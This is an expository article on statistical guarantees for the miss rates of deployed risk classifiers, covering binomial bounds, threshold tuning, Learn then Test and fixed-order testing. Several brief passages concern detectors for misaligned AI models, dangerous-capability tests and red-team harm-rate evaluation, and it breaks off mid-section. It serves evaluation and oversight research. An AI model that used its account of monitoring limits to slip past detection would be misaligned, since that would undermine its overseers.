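# Statistical guarantees on the miss rate of deployed classifiers, and whether an outside auditor can verify them

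## Miss rates, review load and what a labelled sample can show

A risk classifier is a program that scores each item in a stream, giving higher scores to items that look riskier. The items might be card payments, medical scans, posts on a social network or the outputs of a language model. Whoever runs the classifier (the operator) picks a threshold. Human reviewers check the items that score at or above it, and the rest pass without review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) lists fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation among the uses of this arrangement.

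The threshold determines how many items reviewers have to read and how many risky items never reach them. The operator can count the reviewed items directly, but the missed risky items are much harder to count because nobody reads that part of the stream. To learn anything about them, the operator has to take a sample, pay people to label each item in it as risky or safe, and infer from the sample to the stream. At best, the result is a certificate, a statement that a named setting (here, a threshold) has an error rate of at most some target $\alpha$ on a named population of items. The procedure used to produce the certificate errs with probability at most $\delta$. An outside auditor who wants to confirm the certificate faces the same problem, usually with less access.

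### One queue, four rates

Suppose a queue holds 1,000,000 items and 10,000 of them are risky, a prevalence of 1%. The threshold flags 50,000 items for review, of which 9,500 are risky. The other 500 risky items are in the unflagged pool, the 950,000 items that pass.

The miss rate is the share of risky items that the classifier fails to flag (500 out of 10,000, or 5%). Many fields instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate (here 95%). The missed mass is the share of all items that are both risky and unflagged (500 out of 1,000,000, or 0.05%). The false omission rate is the share of unflagged items that are risky (500 out of 950,000, or about 0.053%). The review load is the share of all items that go to reviewers (5%).

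All three error rates count the same 500 items and differ only in what they divide by. With $\pi$ for the prevalence, $L$ for the miss rate, $B$ for the review load, $r$ for the missed mass and $F$ for the false omission rate,

$$r = \pi L = (1-B)F.$$

When risky items are rare (small $\pi$), $r$ and $F$ look tiny almost regardless of what the classifier does. A few other ways of running the same queue show this.

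| What the operator flags | Review load | Risky items missed | Miss rate | Missed mass | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Half the items, by coin toss | 50% | 5,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| The 50,000 highest scores | 5% | 500 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.053% |
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

If 1% of items are unsafe, an operator could switch the classifier off and truthfully report that 99% of the items it let pass were safe. Flagging items by coin toss would reduce the missed mass, the share of all items that are unsafe and let pass, to 0.5% without using any information about the items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) warn in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, at 1% prevalence, a certificate that the missed mass is at most 0.5% guarantees a recall of only 50%.

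Missed mass may be the right quantity to control if the harm comes from the number of risky items that get through, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari let the choice depend on the application. But converting a bound on the missed mass into a bound on the miss rate requires knowing the prevalence, or at least a lower bound on it.

Lawyers have already met this problem in large lawsuits, where the parties search document collections with classifiers and call the false omission rate "elusion". e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) distinguishes recall, the proportion of all relevant documents that the search retrieved, from elusion, the proportion of rejected documents that were relevant. One shortcut is to infer recall from a sample of the rejected documents, since on a given collection recall falls as elusion rises. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*,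 a post from an association of e-discovery specialists, reports that Grossman and four colleagues compared this shortcut with a stratified sample in 2024, on 169,000 documents from a real review. The shortcut put recall at 94% in one instance, compared with 65% from the stratified sample, and at 91% in another, compared with 55%.

### Why a miss rate needs a review load and a threshold

The last row of the table has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because reviewers have to read the entire queue. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state formally that the rule that selects every item has zero missed mass on every population, so minimising the miss rate with no other constraint can always lead to that rule. They therefore minimise the review load subject to a cap on the missed mass. Muric and Minton instead fix a review budget and maximise the number of correct decisions within it. Under either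 approach, a bound on misses is meaningful only when reported with the review load needed to achieve it. Measuring the review load requires no labels, since the operator just counts the flagged items.

Muric and Minton also estimate misses without labels. They assume that each score is a perfectly calibrated probability, so that 2% of the items scoring 0.02 really are risky. The expected number of misses is then the sum of the scores below the threshold. If the 950,000 unflagged scores in the example add up to 500, the operator should expect 500 misses. This estimate depends on the calibration, and small errors at the bottom of the scale, where almost all the items lie, can change it substantially. If unflagged items are twice as risky as their scores imply, the misses double to 1,000 and the miss rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%, with no change in any number the operator can see. A labelled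 sample removes the need to assume that the scores are calibrated.

Developers often describe a classifier by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single figure that does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots the share of risky items flagged against the share of safe items flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen risky item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is a fair summary of how well the scores rank items, but it barely constrains the miss rate at any one threshold.

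Two classifiers with the same AUROC can have very different miss rates at the same review load. Suppose both score a queue of a million items, 10,000 of them risky. Classifier A scores 95% of the risky items above every safe item and the other 5% below every safe item. Classifier B gives all the risky items nearly the same score, just high enough to beat 95% of the safe ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If reviewers read the 50,000 highest-scoring items, they see 9,500 risky items under A, a miss rate of 5%. Under B, 49,500 safe items outscore every risky one, so reviewers see only 500 risky items and the miss rate is 95%. If the review load rises from 5% to 5.95% of the queue, B misses nothing, while A still misses 500 risky items, which reviewers would reach only after reading every safe item.

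*PSA*, a post about detectors for misaligned AI models, asks researchers to report the share of true cases caught at fixed false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that reliably extracts a secret from one person in a thousand is serious even if it only guesses for everyone else. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same AUROC without being serious. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1% would put 9,900 safe items into the queue. Reporting this way ties the miss rate to a threshold, but the rate is still only an estimate from however many labelled items the researcher had.

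### From a count of misses to a bound

Now fix one threshold and leave it alone. Draw $n$ risky items independently from the population that the classifier serves, and count how many score below the threshold. Call that count $k$. (Finding risky items takes a lot of labelling, which the table below prices.) If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of seeing $k$ misses or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{n-i}.$$

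This chance shrinks as $q$ grows, because a worse classifier is less likely to produce so few misses. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson used this fact to derive a bound in 1934. They excluded every value of $q$ for which the chance is less than $\delta$, because the sample would have been implausibly lucky. The largest remaining value is the upper bound, $U_n(k,\delta)$.

The bound is wrong only if it falls below the true miss rate. This happens only when the procedure rejects the true rate, which requires a count of misses so low that the probability of that count or a lower one, at that rate, is below $\delta$. So the procedure errs with probability at most $\delta$, for any sample size and any true miss rate. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. It tends to be a little cautious because misses come in whole numbers,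 which usually makes the error probability somewhat lower than $\delta$.

With no misses the sum has a single term, $(1-q)^n$. Setting it equal to $\delta$ gives

$$U_n(0,\delta) = 1-\delta^{1/n},$$

and so, to show a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ from a clean sample, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\alpha))}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) this is close to $3/\alpha$, the rule of three. The table below also covers samples with one or two misses. For samples with no misses, it shows how many labels are needed when 1% of items are risky and the labeller has to find them by reading a random sample.

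| Miss rate to show, at 95% confidence | Risky items, no misses | Risky items, one miss | Risky items, two misses | Random items to label for the no-miss case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | about 5,900 |
| at most 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | about 29,900 |
| at most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | about 299,500 |

The last column shows how many items must be labelled to find an average of 59 risky ones, and its bottom figure, 5,900, is nearly a third of the whole queue. A random sample of that size will often hold fewer than 59, so an operator who wants a 95% chance of finding at least that many should plan to label about 7,200 items. The bound is valid for any number of risky items found, but it is looser when there are fewer. For example, 50 risky items with no misses give a bound of 5.8%, whereas 59 would give 5%.

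The number of labels needed scales inversely with prevalence. If only one item in a thousand were risky, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives this as one reason legal teams have been moving to elusion tests on the rejected documents. Those tests save labels if the target is a low false omission rate, but an operator who wants to certify a 5% miss rate by bounding the missed mass saves almost none. At 1% prevalence the missed mass has to be at most 0.05%, and showing that takes a random sample of 5,990 items with no misses among them.

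### When a miss turns up

If a sample is only just large enough to meet its target with zero misses, one miss pushes the bound above the target. With 59 risky items, one miss raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%, and two raise it to 10.3%. With 299 items, one miss gives a bound of about 1.6% and two give about 2.1%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a similar case for missed mass, in a corpus of 100,000 sentences where a filter flags 30,000. They sample 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences and set the failure probability at 2.5%. If none of the 300 is relevant, the upper bound on the number of relevant sentences missed is 853. One relevant sentence in the sample raises the bound to 1,287 and two raise it to 1,668, so even one puts the bound above a target of 1% of the corpus, which is 1,000 sentences.

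A test that allows no misses can fail good classifiers as well as bad ones. Suppose the true miss rate is 1%, a fifth of the 5% target. The chance that 59 risky items contain no miss is $0.99^{59}$, or about 55%, so the operator fails the test almost half the time. Larger samples that allow a few misses make a good classifier more likely to pass. With the same 1% miss rate, the chance of passing is about 76% for a test of 93 items that allows one miss, and about 87% for a test of 124 items that allows two.

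The operator can't start with the plan for 59, find a miss, label 34 more risky items and then read the result off the column for one miss. That gives a classifier two chances to pass. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the chance of passing on either attempt is about 7.5%, not the 5% stated on the certificate. Testers who want to look at results as they come in need a procedure that accounts for those repeated checks.

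Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offered such a procedure for a closely related problem in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Testers can easily show that an AI model has a dangerous capability, but they seldom show rigorously that it lacks one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided test to determine when a tester who has seen $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials may conclude that the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold $p_0$. Bounding a miss rate is the same problem, with misses counted instead of successes. Besides exact tests for a fixed number of trials, they derive a sequential test that gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also add corrections for testing many capabilities at once. They apply these methods to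 published evaluations and show that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

The shortage gets worse as the event gets rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, more than the 299 needed for a harm rate of 1%, but too few for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to produce no harmful output on all 520 prompts as a model with half that rate, so a clean run barely helps to tell the two apart.

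95% confidence means that the procedure has a 5% chance, over possible samples, of yielding a false bound. Kaur's comparison also shows that this differs from the chance that this particular classifier is worse than its bound, which depends on what one believed beforehand. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5% by a factor of ten, compared with the 299 that suffice for the certificate.

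### What has to be true of the sample

The binomial formula treats the sampled items as independent draws from the population in deployment. This assumption easily fails because risky items tend to arrive in groups of similar items. Suppose a sample holds 60 risky items and the classifier misses none, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate. If those items are six spam campaigns with ten near-copies each, and the classifier catches or misses each campaign whole, the sample contains only six independent observations and the bound rises to about 39%.

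Published AI evaluations have the same problem with their denominators. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an audit of developers' reported results, found that one OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, and that an Anthropic figure counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials. A reported 0% also does not establish that there were no events if the report gives no denominator or rounding rule. For example, two events in 500 trials round to 0% but support an upper bound on the event rate of about 1.25%, whereas zero events would support 0.6%.

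Statisticians often need only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence. Items are exchangeable if shuffling their order would leave every probability unchanged. A future item is then statistically like the sampled ones. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are draws the operator makes from the finite queue without putting items back, although these are not independent because each draw slightly changes what remains. The exact calculation for draws without replacement uses the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial, and with zero misses the binomial bound is conservative. The difference matters when the sample is a large part of the whole. Certifying a miss rate of at most 0.1% for this one queue, with its 10,000 risky items, takes a sample of about 2,400 risky items with no misses, compared with 2,995 under the binomial formula. A certificate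 about next month's items cannot use the smaller sample, and it also requires next month's items to resemble this month's.

The sample also has to come from the whole stream. Risky items that reviewers found in their queue can't be used to count misses, because the classifier flagged all of them.

Labelling errors can also make the measured miss rate too low. A risky item disguised well enough to fool the classifier may also fool the human labeller, and it is then left out of both the count of misses and the count of risky items. Suppose labellers in the running example recognise all 9,500 flagged risky items but only half of the 500 unflagged ones. The measured miss rate would then be 250 out of 9,750, or 2.6%, when the true rate is 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a partial correction, which requires someone to establish that labellers recognise at least a fraction $s$ of risky items.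 Dividing the bound on missed mass by $s$ then keeps it valid, so a fraction of 80% makes the bound a quarter larger. This correction alone is not enough for recall, because safe items that labellers wrongly call risky can inflate the number of risky items the classifier appears to catch.

Finally, the threshold must be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The derivation gives the probability of a low count of misses at a fixed threshold. If an operator lowers the threshold until the sample contains no misses, the formula for zero misses no longer applies.

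## Choosing a threshold without losing the guarantee

An operator with a labelled sample usually tries many thresholds on it and, among those whose observed miss rate meets the target, keeps the one that needs the least review. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, do this for a system that screens AI-written solutions to mathematical problems before human experts read them. A miss here is a valid solution that the system rejects. They pick the threshold that rejects the most invalid solutions while keeping the observed miss rate within 0%, 5% or 10%, and they state that they do not address the calibration problem. The observed rate is good enough for comparing methods on a benchmark, but not for a certificate, because the operator has used the same labels both to pick the threshold and to measure its miss rate.

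### Why a tuned threshold misses more than it seems to

Suppose the calibration sample (the labelled items the operator uses to pick the threshold) holds 100 risky items and the target miss rate $\alpha$ is 10%. The operator raises the threshold until any further rise would produce an eleventh miss. The threshold then equals the eleventh-lowest score among the risky items, so ten of them fall below it and the observed miss rate is exactly 10%.

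The true miss rate tends to be higher than the observed 10%. The 100 scores divide the population of risky items into 101 slices, each holding 1/101 of the population on average. Eleven slices lie below the threshold, so the true miss rate averages 11/101, or 10.9%. The observed rate is lower because none of the 100 items falls between the tenth-lowest score and the eleventh, where some new risky items will fall and be missed.

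Even with a bias of only 0.9 percentage points, the true miss rate in this example exceeds the 10% target in 58% of samples, because the rate varies from sample to sample and the operator has left no margin for that variation. With only 20 risky items and two permitted misses, the average miss rate rises to 14.3% and the chance of exceeding the target rises to 68%.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) found the same thing by simulation. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each, about half of them from the class they wanted to protect. On every data set they tuned the threshold until the observed error on that class was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no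 better.

### Setting the threshold by rank

Tong and colleagues address this by permitting fewer observed misses than the target alone would allow, and calculating how many fewer. They use Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps the more serious kind of error and minimises the other kind subject to that cap. Here the cap is on misses, and the error to minimise is flagging safe items. The rule has four steps.

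1. Train the scoring model on other data and freeze it.
2. Score $n$ risky items that played no part in the training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\delta.$$

4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, which leaves $k-1$ of the sampled risky items unflagged.

This works because the threshold misses more than 10% of risky items only if it lies above the entire lowest-scoring 10% of risky items in the population. Since the threshold is the $k$-th lowest sampled score, that can happen only if fewer than $k$ of the sampled items come from that group. Each sampled item has a 10% chance of coming from the group, so the number that do is binomial, and the sum above is the chance of getting fewer than $k$. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model ranks items or on whether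 its scores are calibrated probabilities. Tied scores make the rule more cautious.

With 100 risky items, a target of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the calculation runs as follows.

| Threshold placed at | Sampled risky items missed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th-lowest risky score | 10 | 10.9% | 58.3% |
| 8th-lowest | 7 | 7.9% | 20.6% |
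| 6th-lowest | 5 | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 5th-lowest | 4 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Lowest | 0 | 1.0% | 0.003% |

The sixth-lowest score narrowly fails, so $k=5$. The operator may miss four of the 100 sampled items, where ordinary tuning would have allowed ten. (Tong and colleagues count from the other end of the scale, so their formula puts the same threshold at rank 96.)

The rank rule with $k=1$ also covers the case where an operator lowers the threshold until the sample contains no misses, which the zero-miss formula does not cover. It gives the same sample size as that formula, so 59 risky items are enough for a 5% target at 95% confidence. An operator who adjusts only a threshold on a single score can therefore tune to zero misses without weakening the guarantee. Errors arise when the operator treats the observed miss rate as the true rate or tunes other things as well.

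With too few risky items even $k=1$ fails. The minimum is the same as for a clean sample at a fixed threshold, which is 29 items for a 10% target at 95% confidence. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for this case and 29 for a 5% target at 90% confidence; the formula gives the reverse.)

Tong and colleagues apply their method to forecasts of state-led mass killing. Of their 6,365 observations, 60 precede the start of a mass killing. They use half of the 60 to train the model and the other 30 to set the threshold. They suggest that a 20% upper bound on the miss rate, held with 90% confidence, is reasonable if political scientists can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the safe cases. With that bound, the rule permits two misses among the 30.

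### Dividing the failure probability over a grid

The rank rule covers one score and one threshold. Operators often choose among several classifiers too, which makes it more likely that one will appear to meet the target by luck. Suppose 20 classifiers each miss 15% of risky items at the review load the operator can handle, and the operator tests each on its own sample of 100 risky items. Each has about a 10% chance of showing ten misses or fewer, and so appearing to meet a 10% target. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 88%.

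A simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the failure probability among the candidates. Before looking at any labels, the operator writes down $N$ candidate settings, then computes the binomial upper bound for each at failure probability $\delta/N$ instead of $\delta$ and keeps those whose bound is at most $\alpha$. Each bound has a chance of at most $\delta/N$ of being false, so the chance that any of them is false is at most $\delta$. This holds even if all the candidates share one sample and their results are strongly correlated.

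Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) generalize this in *Learn then Test*. For each setting, they use the calibration sample to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and they certify the setting if that hypothesis is rejected. Since the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the operator can choose any of them, for instance the one with the smallest review load on the same sample.

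Dividing the allowed error probability by the number of candidate thresholds makes the test for each candidate stricter. In the example with 100 risky items and a 10% target, dividing by 20 cuts the permitted misses from four to two. Dividing by 1,000 cuts them to zero, and dividing by 2,000 means no candidate can pass. Neighbouring thresholds give nearly identical results, so a fine grid makes every test stricter while adding almost no new information.

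*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how testing many rules increases the amount of data needed, using an image classifier that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The study fixes 315 rules in advance, combining five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three sample sizes, and tests each rule at a failure probability of 0.05/315. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images, a rule then needs at least 171 accepted images with no errors, compared with 59 if only one rule had been fixed in advance. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores had no rule that met the 5% target. With 1,000, the best score in the reported comparison accepted 84.8% of test images at an observed error rate of 2.05%. The gap between 2.05% and 5% is mostly the margin that the proof requires.

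### Testing in a fixed order

Learn then Test also offers a method that avoids dividing the failure probability. It suits cases where the operator knows beforehand which settings are safest.

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the candidate thresholds from the safest (the lowest) upwards.
2. At the first threshold, count the misses and compute the chance of seeing so few if the true miss rate were exactly $\alpha$. This chance is the p-value.
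3. If the p-value is at most $\delta$, the threshold passes, and the operator moves to the next one.
4. At the first failure, stop. The operator may use any threshold that passed, and will normally choose the last.

Every test uses the full $\delta$ because the operator can make an error only by passing the first threshold on the list whose true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$. All the thresholds before it are safe, and the operator can't reach the later ones without passing it. The operator doesn't know which threshold it is, but the population determines it before anyone draws the sample, so the chance of passing it is at most $\delta$. If every threshold on the list is safe, no error is possible.

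In the example, a threshold passes if it misses at most four of the 100 risky items. Misses can only increase as the threshold rises, so the test selects the highest listed threshold with four misses or fewer. The rank rule gives the same answer, apart from differences due to the spacing of the list. Adding more thresholds to the list does not weaken the guarantee.

The operator must choose the order independently of the calibration labels. Any such order keeps the guarantee, but in a poor one, a setting near the front may fail and end the test before it reaches the good settings behind it. When the best order is unclear, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest either learning an order on a separate part of the data or starting the test at several points on the list and dividing $\delta$ by the number of starting points.

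*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), which certifies policies for when a language model should answer, shows how much the order can matter. Across 300 combinations of calibration samples and data splits, the Bonferroni correction never certified a policy, while two orders based on prices fitted to other problems certified one in 23 and 22 combinations. Fixed-order testing therefore helped, but it still failed to certify any policy in over 90% of the combinations, and at a stricter target of 0.5% no order certified anything. The comparison uses only one answer per problem because errors on the same problem were correlated (at 0.45) and so could not be treated as independent draws.

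Fixed-order testing covers only one list of thresholds. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which certifies how much of its stored computation a language model can discard, points out that choosing between the results of several lists needs a further correction or fresh data. An operator comparing five classifiers could run one list for each at a failure probability of 1%. With 100 risky items, that lowers the permitted misses from four to three, a smaller reduction than correcting for every threshold of every classifier would require.

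Some operators want to cap two error rates at once, such as misses and false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger one. A setting that breaks a limit can pass only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit, so each test can use the full $\delta$. *When to Forget* (2026), which certifies rules for editing the context of long-running AI agents, splits its 5% failure probability into 2.5% for each of two error rates. Its guarantee is valid, but by this argument the split is stricter than necessary.

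### The upper-bound rule

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, reached a similar rule before Learn then Test. They wanted to cap the average loss from leaving out the right label when a classifier returns a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses for one scan. The same rule works for a threshold, because lowering the threshold flags more items and so misses fewer, just as adding diagnoses to a set makes it less likely to leave out the right one.

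Let $U(t)$ be an upper bound on the miss rate at threshold $t$, computed from the calibration sample as if $t$ had been fixed in advance. The operator takes the highest threshold at which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, stays below the target:

$$\hat t=\sup\{t: U(t')<\alpha \text{ for every } t'\le t\}.$$

With 100 risky items, the exact binomial bound on the miss rate is 8.9% after four misses and 10.2% after five. For a 10% target, the rule therefore stops at the fifth-lowest risky score, as the rank rule does.

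The proof again needs the bound to hold at only one threshold. The true miss rate never falls as the threshold rises, so it reaches $\alpha$ at one boundary $t^*$, and every threshold below $t^*$ is safe. The operator can end up above $t^*$ only if the bound at $t^*$ was below $\alpha$, although the true rate there equals $\alpha$. Because $t^*$ is a fixed point, the probability that the bound is false there is at most $\delta$.

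This argument requires the error rate to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. If the rate rose above the target, fell back and rose again, it would cross the target at several thresholds. An operator who accepted any threshold with a low enough bound would have several chances to be wrong, and Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity their proof would need bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously. Their formula does provide a safeguard by requiring every lower threshold to pass too. When the thresholds come from a finite list, this requirement turns the rule into a fixed-order test, which does not need monotonicity. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses that version when the error rate can move in both directions.

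The upper-bound rule is more general than the rank rule because it can weight misses by severity. In an example from Bates and colleagues, leaving out a stroke costs 100 and leaving out a normal result costs 0.1. A content moderator could give a missed threat more weight than a missed insult. The weighted loss still shrinks as the threshold falls, but it is no longer a count, so the operator needs a different bound. The choice of bound matters greatly in small samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound for any loss between 0 and 1, adds 12.2 percentage points to the observed rate when there are 100 items and $\delta$ is 5%, so it could not certify a 10% target even with no misses. For plain counts of misses, Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound.

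All of these rules assume that the operator fixes $\alpha$ beforehand. In practice, an operator may want to see how much review each target would require before choosing one. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) allows this by computing upper bounds that hold at every threshold simultaneously. The operator can inspect the trade-offs, pick any threshold and report its bound. Bounds that hold at every threshold have to be wider. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the practical performance of the simultaneous bounds they tested "quite poor", and explained that these solve a harder problem than risk control requires.

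Current software follows the division between the two frameworks. The documentation for a Python library, MAPIE's *Risk Control*, assigns risk-controlling prediction sets to error rates that move one way and Learn then Test to a wider range, including those that do not. (It also offers conformal risk control, which bounds an error rate on average and not for the particular threshold in use.)

### When nothing passes

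Each method can fail to produce a certificate. The sample may hold too few risky items, or the correction for testing a grid of thresholds may be too severe. According to MAPIE, some combinations of model, data, target and confidence level have no valid setting. For a queue with human reviewers, the natural fallback is to send every item to review, which needs no statistical proof. Nie and colleagues likewise send every solution to the experts when no useful threshold meets their limit.

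For a cap on the miss rate, the more common problem is a valid certificate that saves reviewers almost no work. Given 29 risky items and a 10% target, the rank rule will always return some threshold. But if the model gives a few risky items lower scores than almost all the safe ones, that threshold may flag nearly the whole queue for review.

A second test on a new sample gives the classifier another chance to pass, just as adding labels after a failed test does. An operator who wants the option of a second test can plan for it by running each test at the 2.5% level, which keeps the total chance of wrongly passing the classifier to at most 5%.

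The failure probability $\delta$ applies to all attempts, including those that end without a certificate, so $\delta=5\%$ doesn't mean that 95% of published certificates are true. Imagine 1,000 operators whose candidate settings all have true miss rates slightly above the target. At $\delta=5\%$, up to 50 of them will obtain a certificate by luck, and all of those certificates will be false. The guarantee still holds, because at most 5% of attempts produced a false certificate. To judge the published certificates, an auditor would also need to know how many attempts failed.

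### When the target is the false omission rate

Raising the threshold adds items to the unflagged pool. If the new items are less risky than those already there, the false omission rate falls, even though the number of misses has gone up.

The queue in the running example has 1,000,000 items, 10,000 of them risky. Suppose some of the lowest-scoring items are ones the model cannot read properly, such as text hidden inside images, and that these are riskier than the ordinary items scored just above them.

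| Threshold | Unflagged items | Risky items missed | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| Middle | 100,000 | 65 | 0.65% | 0.065% |
| High | 200,000 | 465 | 4.65% | 0.23% |

With a target of 0.1%, only the middle threshold is acceptable. A fixed-order test that began at the low threshold would most likely stop before reaching it. The rank rule does not help because it uses only risky items, and the false omission rate also depends on the safe ones. The proof of the upper-bound rule does not apply either. The operator can still correct for testing a grid of thresholds, or test in a fixed order from a sensible starting point.

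A very low threshold also leaves few unflagged items, and only those count towards this test. A random sample of 10,000 items from this queue would include about 100 below the low threshold. Even if all 100 were safe, they could only show that the false omission rate is at most 3%. The thresholds that send the most items to review are the hardest to certify, so starting with them can end the test at once.

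Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, handle this problem by skipping thresholds with too few unflagged items. They certify false omission rates for models that score prompts, records of AI agents' actions and retrieved documents. At a 5% target and a failure probability of 10%, a threshold needs at least 45 unflagged items in the calibration sample, because 44 would be too few to certify it even if all of them were safe. They then test the remaining thresholds in ascending order. Strictly, their theorem requires the list of thresholds to be chosen independently of the calibration sample, but this screen uses counts from that sample. An operator could stay within the theorem by choosing the starting threshold from a separate batch of scores, which would not need labels.

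Messoudi and Mansar compared ordinary tuning with fixed-order testing on 47 pairs of models and datasets, at six targets from 5% to 50%. Where the rate on the test set was defined, it exceeded the target in 108 of 209 cases (51.7%) after tuning to the observed rate and in 12 of 153 (7.8%) after fixed-order testing. The 7.8% figure does not directly test the 10% failure probability, because the test sets are finite samples and the same 47 pairs recur at every target. Still, the difference is large, and tuning failed about as often as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues.

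Requiring the guarantee left fewer pairs with a threshold. At the 5% target, fixed-order testing returned a threshold for 10 of the 47 pairs, compared with 23 for ordinary tuning. None of the 10 exceeded the target on the test set, but 19 of the 23 did. Messoudi and Mansar study fully automated systems, so when no threshold passes, the system blocks every prompt or keeps every document instead of calling in reviewers.

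A certified threshold can be less cautious than the one an operator would otherwise choose. An operator who trusts a model's scores as probabilities might set the threshold equal to the target. At a 15% target, this let through 68.7% of the safe prompts in one moderation dataset scored by a model called Jev. Fixed-order testing found a higher threshold that let through 96.8%, with a test-set false omission rate of 12.8%. But between 44% and 67% of the items in these test sets are risky. In a queue where 1% are risky, letting everything through would meet a 15% target, and certifying a useful target would require a far larger sample.

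Certifying the error rate among accepted items predates Learn then Test. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let an image classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, and bound its error rate on the images it does answer. Like the false omission rate, this rate is the number of errors divided by the number of items the system lets through. To avoid testing every threshold, they run a binary search over the confidence scores in the sample, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ labelled images, and divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. With about 5,000 calibration images and a failure probability of 0.1%, they certified an error rate below 1%. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

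Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search visits needs more argument than the published proof sketch gives. The sketch applies the bound for a fixed threshold at every step, but each step depends on the previous step's results on the same labels. The search could have visited many other thresholds, and the division does not obviously account for them. Fixing a grid of thresholds, or the order in which to test them, beforehand avoids the question.

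The same problem arises in medical screening. In *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, Sesia and Svetnik (2025) select cancer patients for less intensive care. In one example, a trial allows at most a 10% chance of an adverse event within three months among the patients it enrols. They classify ordinary tuning as a heuristic that selects many patients but gives no guarantee for the chosen threshold. Simultaneous bounds give a guarantee but select few patients, and fixed-order testing falls in between. Follow-up ends early for some patients, so Sesia and Svetnik have to estimate the missing outcomes, which makes their guarantees approximate.

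An operator can also certify the missed mass instead of the non-monotone false omission rate. The missed mass can only rise with the threshold, so the upper-bound rule applies. Dividing the certified bound by the unflagged share of the queue, which the operator can count without labels, gives a bound on the false omission rate. In the example, a tenth of the queue goes unflagged at the middle threshold, so a certified missed mass of at most 0.01% there would establish a false omission rate of at most 0.1%.

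## A guarantee on average and a guarantee for the threshold in use

The rank rule, the upper-bound rule and fixed-order testing all certify the threshold the operator has just chosen, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$. Researchers also call the result of conformal risk control a guarantee, but it is a different and usually weaker one. It bounds the miss rate averaged over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, with no $\delta$, so it does not certify a particular threshold.

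### Deriving the average guarantee

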